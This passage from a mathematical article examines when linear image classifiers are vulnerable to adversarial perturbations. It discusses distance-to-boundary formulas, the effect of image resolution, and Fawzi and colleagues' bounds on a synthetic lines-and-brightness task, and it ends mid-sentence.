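# When linear classifiers are, and are not, vulnerable to adversarial examples

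## Linear classifiers, small perturbations and the claim that linearity is enough

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly, although the correct label has not changed. For example, changing every pixel of an animal photograph by an amount too small to see can make a program that had recognised the animal name a different one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep neural networks and could produce such an image for every sample they tried. They also fooled much simpler classifiers. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, each valued between 0 and 1, an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel was enough to reduce one linear classifier's accuracy on its training images to zero. A network with two hidden layers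 needed a similar distortion of 0.058.

Linear classifiers are useful for studying adversarial examples because their behaviour follows from a few lines of algebra. A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each of the n coordinates of an input x (for an image, the pixel values) by a fixed weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score, f(x) = w·x + b. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The weight vector w, which lists the weights, and the constant b are chosen from labelled examples during training. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is perpendicular to w and is a line when n = 2 and a hyperplane in general.

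Accuracy on ordinary inputs and resistance to altered ones are separate properties. The risk is the probability that the classifier mislabels an unperturbed input. The robust error is the probability that it mislabels an input after the worst perturbation of a given size, so the risk is the robust error at size zero. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) instead measure the smallest perturbation that changes each input's predicted label and average those sizes over the data, so they don't need to fix a size in advance. They write this average distance to the boundary as ρ_adv. The measure ignores the true labels, so, as they point out, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless. A robustness figure therefore means little without the risk.

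### How far an input lies from the boundary

Adding a perturbation r to x changes the score from f(x) to f(x) + w·r, because the score is a weighted sum. The perturbed point reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). How small r can be depends on how one measures its size.

The l2 norm of r is its ordinary Euclidean length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in score, |w·r|, is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, with equality only when r points along w or directly against it. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is therefore parallel to w and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

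The l-infinity norm of a perturbation r is its largest change to any one coordinate. An attacker who may change one pixel by 0.01 may therefore change every pixel by 0.01 without increasing the norm. The attacker does best to use the full allowance on every coordinate, raising or lowering each according to the sign of its weight. Coordinate i then changes f by its absolute weight times the allowance, so the total change is the allowance times the l1 norm ‖w‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute weights. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁, and the best perturbation is a multiple of sign(w), the vector of the weights' signs.

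Both results divide the size of the score by the dual norm of w, which determines how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score. The dual norm is the l2 norm for l2 perturbations and the l1 norm for l-infinity perturbations. Dividing by it also makes the distance independent of the scale of w and b, since multiplying both by ten makes every score ten times larger but doesn't change any label or distance.

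A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let w = (3, 4), b = −10 and the input x = (3, 2). The score of x is 9 + 8 − 10 = 7.

| | l2 norm | l-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| Dual norm of w | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Distance to the boundary | 7/5 = 1.4 | 7/7 = 1 |
| Best perturbation | (−0.84, −1.12), along w | (−1, −1), along sign(w) |
| Point reached | (2.16, 0.88) | (2, 1) |

Both points have a score of zero, and any further step in the same direction changes the label. Each attack is the best only under its own norm. The move along sign(w) has a Euclidean length of about 1.414, slightly more than the 1.4 of the move along w. The move along w changes one coordinate by 1.12, more than the largest change of 1 in the move along sign(w).

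The worst-case perturbation of a linear classifier has an exact formula. No such formula exists for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues had to approximate the smallest perturbation by numerical search. If y is the true label, written as +1 or −1, an input to a linear classifier counts towards the robust error at size ε whenever y·f(x) is at most ε times the dual norm of w. Such an input is either already misclassified or classified correctly by too small a margin.

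A perturbation at right angles to w does not change the score, however long it is, and in high dimensions a randomly chosen direction is almost at right angles to w. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a linear classifier tolerates random noise longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor that grows as √n, where n is the input dimension. A classifier can therefore appear stable in every test with random noise even when the inputs are close to its decision boundary.

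### Small compared with what

Whether a distance of 1.4 from x to the boundary is small depends on how far x is from inputs of the other class. If the nearest such input is 3 units away, the boundary runs roughly halfway between the two, about where it should be. If the nearest is 100 units away, the boundary is needlessly close to x. Fawzi and colleagues make this comparison in their experiments. They find the distance from each training point to the closest training point of the opposite class, average these distances, and call a classifier non-robust when its average distance to the boundary is far below that figure. The comparison makes sense because the straight line between two correctly labelled points of opposite classes must cross the boundary, so neither point can be farther from the boundary than from the other point.

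The size of a perturbation can also be judged by human perception. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, explain that researchers mostly use norms instead because human vision is so hard to measure. Norms match perception only loosely. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, note that the l-infinity norm gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the whole image, though people would not see them as equal.

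The strictest definition of an adversarial example compares the classifier with the true rule. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) calls an altered input an adversarial example only if the classifier labels the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly, and the true class is the same for both. If the true rule is also linear, a correctly labelled input has an adversarial example whenever it lies farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary. If the two boundaries meet at a wide angle, an adversarial example can exist even without that gap, and in the extreme case an attacker can flip the classifier's label while leaving the true score unchanged (a consistent attack). Under this definition, a classifier that has learned the true boundary exactly has no adversarial examples, however close the data lie to that boundary. Robust error,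 by contrast, counts every label flip within the given perturbation size as an error, even when the true class also changes.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, though virtually every input has one nearby, much as every real number has rational numbers nearby. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples occupy broad regions instead, because they found that a network kept mislabelling an image over long stretches as they moved it in the right direction.

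"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts its argument from the limited precision of digital images. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier should therefore give two images the same label when no pixel differs by more than some ε below that precision, at least where the classes are well separated. But adding ε sign(w) to an image changes a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the weight vector. If the n weights, one per pixel, have a mean absolute size of m, this change equals εmn. For fixed ε and m, it therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

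If every weight has size 1 and ε = 0.01, an attacker can move the score by up to 1 on an input with 100 coordinates and by up to 100 on an input with 10,000. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.01 at each of the 10,000 coordinates, with equal probability, typically moves the score by only about 1, because most of the changes cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a kind of "accidental steganography", in which the classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the image contains far stronger signals.

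How fast the change in the score grows with n depends partly on the norm used to measure the perturbation. A change of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates has a Euclidean length of 1, so a perturbation that is tiny in the l-infinity norm need not be tiny in l2. If the attacker is limited to a fixed Euclidean length and the weights are of equal size, the change in the score grows only as √n.

The argument also has a gap. The distance formula shows that the label flips only if εmn exceeds |f(x)|, but f(x) is itself a sum of n weighted terms, so it may grow with n too. Petersen and Zech give a more careful version, in which the weight vector points in a random direction and, with high probability, has an l1 norm much larger than its l2 norm when n is large. The l-infinity distance to the boundary is then far below the Euclidean length of x, so the necessary change per coordinate is small as long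 as x has a moderate length. But if an image gains pixels of the same typical brightness, its length grows in proportion to √n, as does the ratio of the two norms, and the bound stops shrinking. Petersen and Zech call high dimension a potential cause of adversarial examples, which seems the right strength of claim. Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of digits to test whether the score grows as fast as the effect of the perturbation.

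The linear explanation also offered a reason why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training data. The idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets does not explain this. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, so a perturbation against its weights works on them all. They tested this by making adversarial examples on a deep network and passing them to a linear classifier. Where both models erred, the linear one chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for a model built from strongly nonlinear units. This suggests that networks have something in common, but it does not show that linear classifiers must be vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) still lists linearity in high dimensions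 among the most widely accepted explanations, though Machado and colleagues found that same year that the field fully accepted none.

### Three readings of "sufficient"

Goodfellow and colleagues state that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Elsewhere in the paper they make a weaker claim, that a simple linear model "can have" adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, and a stronger one, that linear models "lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbation". The weakest claim requires only one such model to exist, and nobody disputes it. The two stronger claims could mean at least three things, and evidence against one meaning may not refute the others.

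Under the universal reading, every linear classifier with high-dimensional inputs is vulnerable. Classifiers that give every input the same label refute this, so the reading is only worth discussing for accurate classifiers. One accurate linear classifier would still refute it, if the task had many dimensions and the boundary lay far from the data by the yardsticks above. Tanay and Griffin took the linear explanation in this literal sense and set out to build such a case. Goodfellow and colleagues give a reason to think that none exists, which is that a linear function cannot stay constant around each training point and also take different values at different points. This is true, but robustness only requires the score to keep its sign within a small radius. In the two-coordinate example above, the score changes with every step along w, but the input is still 1.4 units from the boundary.

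The task reading says that on some tasks every accurate linear classifier is vulnerable. Refuting it requires showing that every task with an accurate linear classifier also has one that is both accurate and robust, so a single such classifier on one task is not enough. Confirming it takes only one task, provided that the proof covers all accurate linear classifiers on that task, however they were trained. Fawzi and colleagues aim for this kind of result with a bound that holds regardless of the training procedure. Such a proof would still not show whether linearity causes the vulnerability. Linearity is the cause if some nonlinear classifier is both accurate and robust on the same task, but if no classifier of any kind is, the cause is the task itself.

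On the training reading, the claim is that linear classifiers trained in the usual way, by logistic regression or as support vector machines, turn out to be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues support this with a logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s, whose error rises from 1.6% to 99% under attack. Because the claim is a generalisation about common methods and data, an artificial exception does little to refute it. It would be false if ordinary training on realistic tasks regularly gave robust classifiers. If vulnerability instead depended on choices such as the penalty on large weights or the number of training examples, while the classifier stayed linear and about as accurate, the claim would still hold, but linearity alone would not explain the vulnerability. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) illustrates the problem with images that have only two coordinates. Infinitely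 many straight lines separate the classes equally well, but some pass much closer to the data than others, and linearity alone does not determine which one training will produce.

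## Handwritten 3s and 7s: whether a larger image makes a linear classifier easier to fool

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their argument on a very simple model, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability during training. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The model's error rose from 1.6% to 99% when the researchers changed every pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of its weight and the class of the digit. By the distance formula, this means that about 99% of the digits were either already misclassified or within 0.25 of the decision boundary in the l-infinity norm.

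A change of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps of an 8-bit image, whereas the linear explanation starts from changes smaller than one step. When the same researchers attacked GoogLeNet, a deep network for classifying photographs, they changed each pixel by a single step. They argue that the larger change is acceptable for MNIST because its pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so a person can still read the altered digit. This is a fair reason to call the altered digits adversarial, since the true label has not changed. But the experiment shows a linear classifier failing under a plainly visible change to 784 pixels, whereas the argument concerned invisible changes to images with many more. To extend the result to those images, one has to assume that the change needed per pixel shrinks as the image grows.

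### The enlarged digits

Tanay and Griffin argue that a larger image does not make a linear classifier easier to fool, because the weighted sum w·x and the attacker's effect on it both grow in proportion to the number of pixels n, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. The ratio between the two therefore stays constant.

To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the 3s and 7s to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51. They used linear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of nearby original pixels. To make the data more varied, they also added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to every pixel in both the small and large images. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each version. A linear SVM is a linear classifier trained to have a wide margin on both sides of its boundary, with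 some points allowed inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Tanay and Griffin then moved the test digits along the weight vector, the direction that changes the label with the smallest move in the l2 norm. Giving 99% of the digits the wrong label required a move of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones.

The second figure is nearly seven times the first, but Euclidean length grows with the number of pixels even when each pixel changes by the same amount. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives the typical change per pixel:

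- for 28 by 28 pixels, 4.6 / 28 ≈ 0.164;
- for 200 by 200 pixels, 31 / 200 = 0.155.

So both classifiers needed a change of about 0.16 per pixel. If resolution made no difference to the change needed per pixel, the length of the change for the large images would have been 4.6 × 200/28, or 32.9, and the measured value is 6% below that. If the change needed per pixel had fallen in proportion to 1/√n, the large images would have needed only 0.023. The comparison between the two image sizes is clear enough, but it comes from one pair of digits and one strength of regularisation, and Tanay and Griffin note that a weaker penalty on large weights gives a lower error.

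Tanay and Griffin also observe that the perturbations that fool the linear classifiers are visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. The weight vector is therefore close to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a digit to the class whose average image is closer. The perturbation that fools GoogLeNet, by contrast, is a fine-grained pattern that nobody can interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that their perturbation was "not readily recognizable" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. The two papers seem to contradict each other partly because they describe different images. Goodfellow and colleagues were describing the signs of the weights, which give a pixel with a tiny weight the same prominence as a pixel in the middle of a stroke. Tanay and Griffin were describing the weights themselves, in which the strokes stand out. The two descriptions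 can both be right, but Tanay and Griffin have good reason to say that a linear classifier failing in this way does little to explain why GoogLeNet fails under changes that nobody can see.

### Two ways for the score to grow

Whether a larger image helps the attacker depends on how fast the score grows with the number of pixels, n. Suppose every weight is 1, and each pixel averages slightly above 0.5 in one class and the same amount below it in the other. With a bias of −n/2, the boundary lies halfway between the classes, and each pixel adds its deviation from 0.5 to the score. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.01 in the same direction changes the score by 0.01n.

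| | 100 pixels | 10,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of moving every pixel by 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Average score if each pixel deviates by 0.05 at both sizes | 5 | 500 |
| Change per pixel needed to reach the boundary | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average score if the deviation shrinks from 0.05 to 0.005 | 5 | 50 |
| Change per pixel needed to reach the boundary | 0.05 | 0.005 |

When each added pixel carries as much signal as the old ones, the score and the attack both grow like n, so a larger image is no easier to fool, as Tanay and Griffin argue. When the signal per pixel shrinks like 1/√n, the score grows only like √n while the attack still grows like n, yet the classifier can stay accurate. For example, if each pixel varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.25, most of this variation cancels in the sum, and the score has a standard deviation of 2.5 for 100 pixels and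 25 for 10,000. The average score is two standard deviations from the boundary at both sizes, so with roughly normal noise the classifier errs on about 2.3% of inputs. But the change to each pixel needed to cancel the average score is one-tenth as large in the larger image.

The same example shows why the attacker's effect should be compared with the whole score, w·x + b, and not with w·x alone, which Tanay and Griffin's argument uses. In the second case, the attacker has to overcome the brighter class's average score, which grows only from 5 at 100 pixels to 50 at 10,000 pixels. The average w·x for that class grows from 55 to 5,050, about as fast as the attacker's effect, so the ratio of the two barely changes. But nearly all of w·x is common to both classes, and the bias removes that part.

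Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, build a regression task of this second kind out of many weak inputs. As the number of inputs n grows, the prediction error goes to zero, but the effect of an l-infinity attack on the prediction grows like √n. The effect of an attack with a fixed l2 norm does not grow, because the l2 norm of the weights stays at 1.

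The terms of w·x also mostly cancel when the weights have nothing to do with the data, as in the argument of Petersen and Zech. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) starts from the random weights that networks have before training. Engineers usually give these weights a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the output from growing or shrinking sharply as the number of inputs grows. The attacker's effect is then proportional to n × 1/√n = √n, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the linear growth in the 2014 argument to this slower rate. The ratio of the attacker's effect to the score still grows, rather than staying constant as Tanay and Griffin argue, because the score stays about the same size with such weights. But the weights that an SVM learns from 3s and 7s are far from random, as their resemblance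 to the average digits shows.

### What interpolation can test

Enlarging an image by interpolation adds pixels that repeat the signal of their neighbours. In the simplest version, each pixel is copied into a block of b by b identical pixels. Any linear classifier for the small images can be adapted to the enlarged ones by dividing each weight by b², giving the result to all b² copies, and keeping the same bias. Every enlarged image then gets the same score as its original, so the accuracy is unchanged. The l1 norm of the weights is also unchanged, so the l-infinity distance to the boundary, which is the change per pixel needed to reach it, stays the same. The l2 norm of the weights falls by a factor of b, so the l2 distance grows by that factor, as does the Euclidean length of the image.

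*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a counterpart for all classifiers. If l2 perturbations of length ε fool every MNIST classifier on at least a given share of a class, then perturbations of length bε fool every classifier of the enlarged digits on at least that share. The converse also holds. Copying pixels therefore makes the task neither harder nor easier to solve robustly.

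Tanay and Griffin's experiment refutes the claim that more pixels by themselves make a linear classifier easier to fool. The result was almost inevitable for a well-trained classifier, because enlarging images by interpolation makes the score grow in proportion to n. The experiment supports their conclusion that high-dimensional problems "are not necessarily more prone" to adversarial examples. Their stronger claim that the dimensionality argument does not hold goes too far, because the argument holds when the score grows more slowly than n.

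Training may not find a robust classifier of the enlarged digits, even though one exists. Adding to its weights any pattern that sums to zero within each block of copied pixels leaves the score of every enlarged image unchanged, so the accuracy stays the same. But an attacker can make the pixels in a block unequal, and the larger norm of the weights brings the boundary closer. If training starts from random weights, they already contain such a pattern. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training images, so it leaves the pattern unchanged, while a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

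Experiments on deep networks fit this account. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels wide, and copied pixels to make versions 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide. Networks trained on the four sizes were equally accurate, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable, roughly in line with the predicted √n. When the networks were also trained on adversarial examples, a strong form of regularisation, the effect of image size weakened and eventually disappeared, at about the point where accuracy began to suffer. Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinary training on enlarged MNIST digits also gave networks that were much easier to fool on the larger images. Networks trained on adversarial examples tolerated perturbations of twice the Euclidean length when the images were twice as wide, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues attribute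 the weakness of the ordinary networks to the training process, which seems right because the task had not changed.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about needlessly high resolution. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but by three different estimates the digits vary locally in only about 13 to 38 independent directions. They prove that the wider the gap between these two numbers, the smaller the perturbation that fools a fully trained two-layer network. Their theorem requires each cluster of data to have its own small random offset in the extra directions, which the network learns to use. Enlarging an image by copying pixels creates no such offsets, so the theorem does not contradict the result for the linear SVM.

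### Photographs at higher resolution

A camera with more pixels records detail that a smaller image lacks, whereas enlarging the smaller image only interpolates between its existing pixels. The camera's extra pixels may each carry less signal, or a different kind of signal, so shrinking large images is a better test than enlarging small ones. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, did this with photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and computer-generated pictures, each at widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They trained a separate deep network for each size and measured the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change became smaller as the resolution rose.

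Their figures allow a rough comparison with the two kinds of growth. For one network on the seed photographs, an EfficientNet whose inputs were JPEG-compressed as a defence, the typical change per pixel fell from about 0.0054 at the smallest size to 0.0026 at the largest, a factor of 2.1. The number of pixels grew 39-fold, so the change would not have fallen if the score grew like n, and would have fallen by a factor of about 6 if it grew like √n. The measured fall lies in between, though these are deep networks and their other rows differ a good deal. The linear SVMs on 3s and 7s needed changes at least 30 times as large.

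Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, on shrunken versions of larger photographs, the vulnerability of their networks depended on image size much as it had with the copied pixels. But networks trained on adversarial examples achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. Since the added detail helped these networks, it is hard to attribute the vulnerability to the extra pixels alone.

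## Lines and brightness: a task on which every accurate linear classifier is vulnerable

Extra pixels do not by themselves make a linear classifier easier to fool, but there could still be tasks on which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. Fawzi and colleagues constructed such a task with small artificial images. Each image is a square of n pixels, √n on a side. Class 1 images contain one vertical line, and class −1 images contain one horizontal line. Line pixels start at 1 and background pixels at 0. The researchers then add a small number a to every pixel of the class 1 images and subtract a from every pixel of the class −1 images. The line can be in any of √n positions, so the task has only 2√n images, or ten when the images are 5 by 5.

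A person would sort these images by the orientation of the line. But brightness also differs between the classes, because the pixels of a class 1 image add up to √n + na and those of a class −1 image to √n − na. If a is small, nobody would notice the difference, yet the sum separates the two classes perfectly.

A linear classifier can separate the two classes only by their brightness. If the offset a were zero, the average class 1 image would be a uniform grey of 1/√n, because every pixel lies on exactly one of the √n vertical lines. The average class −1 image would be the same grey. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for the average image of that class, so both classes would have the same average score, and the classifier could not score all of one class above zero and all of the other below. The offset makes the task linearly separable by making the two average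 images differ by 2a at every pixel.

Fawzi and colleagues consider the linear classifier

f_lin(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/√n − 1,

which scores every class 1 image a√n and every class −1 image −a√n. Its risk is therefore zero. Its n weights are all 1/√n, so the weight vector has length 1, and the l2 distance from each image to the decision boundary is just the size of the score, a√n. With a = 0.1/√n, that distance is 0.1 whatever the size of the image.

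For 5 by 5 images, this choice makes a equal to 0.02, and each image is 2.84 away from every image of the opposite class. Fawzi and colleagues assume that a perturbation one-tenth as long leaves the true class unchanged. Here that length is 0.28, nearly three times the length needed to fool f_lin. Reducing a can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the images without causing any errors.

Calling f_lin vulnerable assumes that orientation is the true rule. Orientation and brightness both classify all 2√n images correctly, and if brightness defined the classes, a perturbation that flipped the label of f_lin would also flip the true class. Fawzi and colleagues treat orientation as the "strong concept" and brightness as a weak one that carries only partial information about the task. For classifiers with similar risk, they propose the average distance to the boundary, ρ_adv, as a measure of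 how strong a concept a classifier has learned. Treating orientation as the true rule is reasonable for images that people are meant to recognise, but that choice can't be made from the labelled images alone.

### The distance between the class means as a ceiling

Another linear classifier might conceivably do better than f_lin. Fawzi and colleagues rule this out with a theorem about any two-class task. Let m₁ and m₋₁ be the means of the two classes, let M be a number that no input's Euclidean length exceeds, and let R be the classifier's risk. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has no constant term (b = 0), then

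ρ_adv ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂ + 2MR.

In the proof, it is enough to bound the average of |f(x)|, since every input x lies |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ from the boundary. Let y be the true label, +1 or −1. If the classifier labels x correctly, the score has the same sign as y, so |f(x)| = y·f(x). If it labels x wrongly, y·f(x) is negative, so |f(x)| = y·f(x) + 2|f(x)|. The average of |f(x)| therefore equals the average of y·f(x), plus twice the part of the average of |f(x)| that comes from mislabelled inputs.

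The average of y·f(x) is half the average score of class 1 minus half the average score of class −1. Since scores are weighted sums, this is ½ w·(m₁ − m₋₁), which is at most ½‖w‖₂‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. By the same inequality, mislabelled inputs have |f(x)| = |w·x| ≤ ‖w‖₂M, and they make up a fraction R of all inputs, so they add at most 2‖w‖₂MR. Dividing both terms by ‖w‖₂ gives the theorem.

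The general version allows a constant term and classes of unequal size. If p₁ and p₋₁ are the shares of the two classes, it reads

ρ_adv ≤ ‖p₁m₁ − p₋₁m₋₁‖₂ + M(|p₁ − p₋₁| + 4R).

The factor 4 appears because b can be as large as M‖w‖₂ before the classifier gives every input the same label, and a b that large doubles the largest possible score. The term with |p₁ − p₋₁| appears because b no longer cancels when one class is more common.

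The general version of the bound applies to f_lin because f_lin has a constant term of −1, but with equal classes and zero risk both versions reduce to half the distance between the means. On the lines task, the means differ by 2a at each of n pixels, so they are 2a√n apart. No error-free linear classifier can therefore have an average distance above a√n, which is the value f_lin reaches. When a is small, every accurate linear classifier on this task is vulnerable, however it is trained.

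### What the theorem does not promise

The Cauchy–Schwarz step loses nothing only when w points along m₁ − m₋₁, which is the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier. On the lines task f_lin is that classifier. For any other error-free linear classifier on a task with equal classes, the same calculation gives an exact value,

ρ_adv = ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the deviation angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. At 60 degrees the average distance is half the ceiling, and at 89 degrees it is less than 2% of it. Means that lie far apart therefore do not guarantee a robust classifier, and some linear classifiers of half-black and half-white images fall far below the ceiling. The theorem can prove that a task is hard for linear classifiers, but it can't prove that a particular classifier is safe.

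The ceiling also applies only to the average distance from the boundary. Shifting the constant term of f_lin slightly moves the boundary towards one class and away from the other, which leaves the average unchanged. But because distances are never negative, at least half of all inputs must lie closer than twice the average, so a low ceiling leaves a large share of the data vulnerable to small perturbations.

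The general bound rises quickly with errors. For 5 by 5 images with a = 0.02, M is about 2.28, so mislabelling one of the ten images raises the bound from 0.1 to about 1.0. Fawzi and colleagues also found the true limit at each level of risk by checking every way a linear classifier can divide the ten images. Their bound was reasonably close to this limit but exact only at zero risk. The error term is this large partly because ρ_adv ignores the true labels. If a mislabelled input counted as zero, as in the original measurements of Szegedy and colleagues, the same proof would give MR in place of 2MR.

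Fawzi and colleagues expect the means to be close together in many practical tasks, because images of one class vary a lot in position and shape, and they measured how close the means are on digits and photographs. In the journal version of their paper, they add that people seldom apply linear classifiers directly to pixels. A program usually computes features of the image first and applies the classifier to those. The theorem still holds for distances between feature vectors, but two close feature vectors may come from images that are close together or far apart.

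### A classifier that uses the orientation

A classifier that multiplies pixels together can detect the direction of the line. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, Fawzi and colleagues use

f_quad(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄,

where x₁ and x₂ form the left column, from top to bottom, and x₃ and x₄ the right column. Pixels in the same column enter with a plus sign and pixels in the same row with a minus sign. The formula factors into

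f_quad(x) = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃),

and each bracket is the difference between two opposite corners. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves both differences unchanged, so a has no effect on the score. A vertical line on the left makes both differences 1, and one on the right makes both −1, so the product is 1 either way. A horizontal line makes one difference 1 and the other −1, which gives −1.

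To reach the boundary, an attacker has to make one of the two differences zero. Each difference starts at 1 or −1, and the shortest perturbation that cancels it moves the two pixels by ½ each in opposite directions. Its length is √(¼ + ¼) = 1/√2, or about 0.707, for every image and every a. With a = 0.05, the most robust error-free linear classifier reaches only 0.1. The perturbation that fools f_lin makes a hard-to-see change in brightness, while the one that fools f_quad turns a vertical line into something halfway between vertical and horizontal.

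No classifier of any kind could do much better than f_quad. The boundary must cross the straight line between any two correctly labelled images of opposite classes, so the distances from the two images to the boundary add up to at most the distance between the images. On the lines task, all pairs of opposite images are equally far apart, so the average distance from the images to the boundary of any error-free classifier is at most half that separation. For 2 by 2 images with a = 0.05, this limit is 0.714.

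The construction extends to larger images by scoring each image as the sum of its squared column sums minus the sum of its squared row sums. For 2 by 2 images this score is exactly 2f_quad. At any size it is positive for vertical lines, negative for horizontal lines, and does not depend on a. A vertical line makes the column sums unequal but leaves the row sums equal. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero removes half of this unevenness from the columns and adds the same amount to the rows, and its length is √((√n − 1)/2). The table gives average l2 distances to the boundary, with a = 0.1/√n throughout.

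| Pixels n | Offset a | Best error-free linear classifier | Column-and-row classifier | Limit for any error-free classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.714 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.414 | 1.418 |
| 2,500 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 4.950 | 4.951 |

The task itself is therefore easy to solve robustly at every size, and the vulnerability comes from the restriction to linear classifiers.

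### The flexibility explanation

Fawzi and colleagues prove a ceiling for quadratic classifiers too. They consider scores of the form f(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix that holds one weight for each pair of pixels. Among inputs of length 1, the highest and the lowest score must have opposite signs, and neither may be more than K times as large as the other. Let C₁ and C₋₁ be the matrices of second-order moments, whose entries are the average products of two pixels within each class. The bound is then

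ρ_adv ≤ 2√(K‖p₁C₁ − p₋₁C₋₁‖_* + 2KM²R),

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. (Fawzi and colleagues print M instead of M², but the proof needs the square, because a quadratic score can grow with the square of the input's length. The two agree when M = 1.)

The proof follows the linear one with one change. Suppose the lowest score of any input of length 1 is −ν. From an input with a positive score s, an attacker can reach the boundary by moving at most √(s/ν) along the direction of the input with that lowest score. This square root produces the outer root in the theorem. The average of xᵀAx over a class depends only on the average products of pairs of pixels, so the second-order moments take the place of the means.

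For the 2 by 2 images, the nuclear norm of C₁ − C₋₁ is 2 + 8a, which stays above 2 as a and the distance between the means shrink to zero. The quadratic ceiling here is 2√(1 + 4a). At a = 0.05 this is about 2.19, three times the limit of 0.714 for any error-free classifier, so the quadratic theorem rules nothing out on this task. The explicit formula for f_quad shows that a robust quadratic classifier exists, which the high ceiling alone does not prove.

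Fawzi and colleagues conclude from these results that adversarial instability is due to the "low flexibility" of classifiers compared with the difficulty of the task. They present this as an alternative to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. Their account fits the lines task better in one respect, because high dimension plays no part there. A linear classifier is already vulnerable with four pixels, and if a stays fixed while the image grows, the average distance to the classifier's boundary increases. But the two explanations are more similar than they seem, since linear classifiers are the least flexible family in the comparison and replacing them with quadratic ones removes the problem.

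Flexibility, unlike linearity, depends on the task as well as the classifier. If a were 0.5 instead of 0.05, brightness would be an obvious feature, and f_lin would have an average distance of 1 on the 2 by 2 images, more than the 0.707 of f_quad. The linear classifiers would be as linear as before, but the best of them would be robust. Fawzi and colleagues make the same point more generally in the journal version, warning that their bounds do not imply that every linear classifier is less robust than every quadratic one.

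Flexible classifiers make a robust solution possible on the lines task, but they also do not guarantee that training will find it. The family of degree-two polynomials still contains the fragile f_lin, whose products all have zero weight. Neither f_lin nor f_quad makes any errors, so minimizing errors alone does not favor f_quad.

### Why random noise rarely finds the weak direction

The √n gap between random noise and the worst perturbation also applies to f_lin, and Fawzi and colleagues prove it with explicit constants. Around each input, they take the length at which a perturbation in a uniformly random direction flips the label with probability ε, and they average this length over the data to get ρ_unif. For a linear classifier and any ε below 1/12, they prove that

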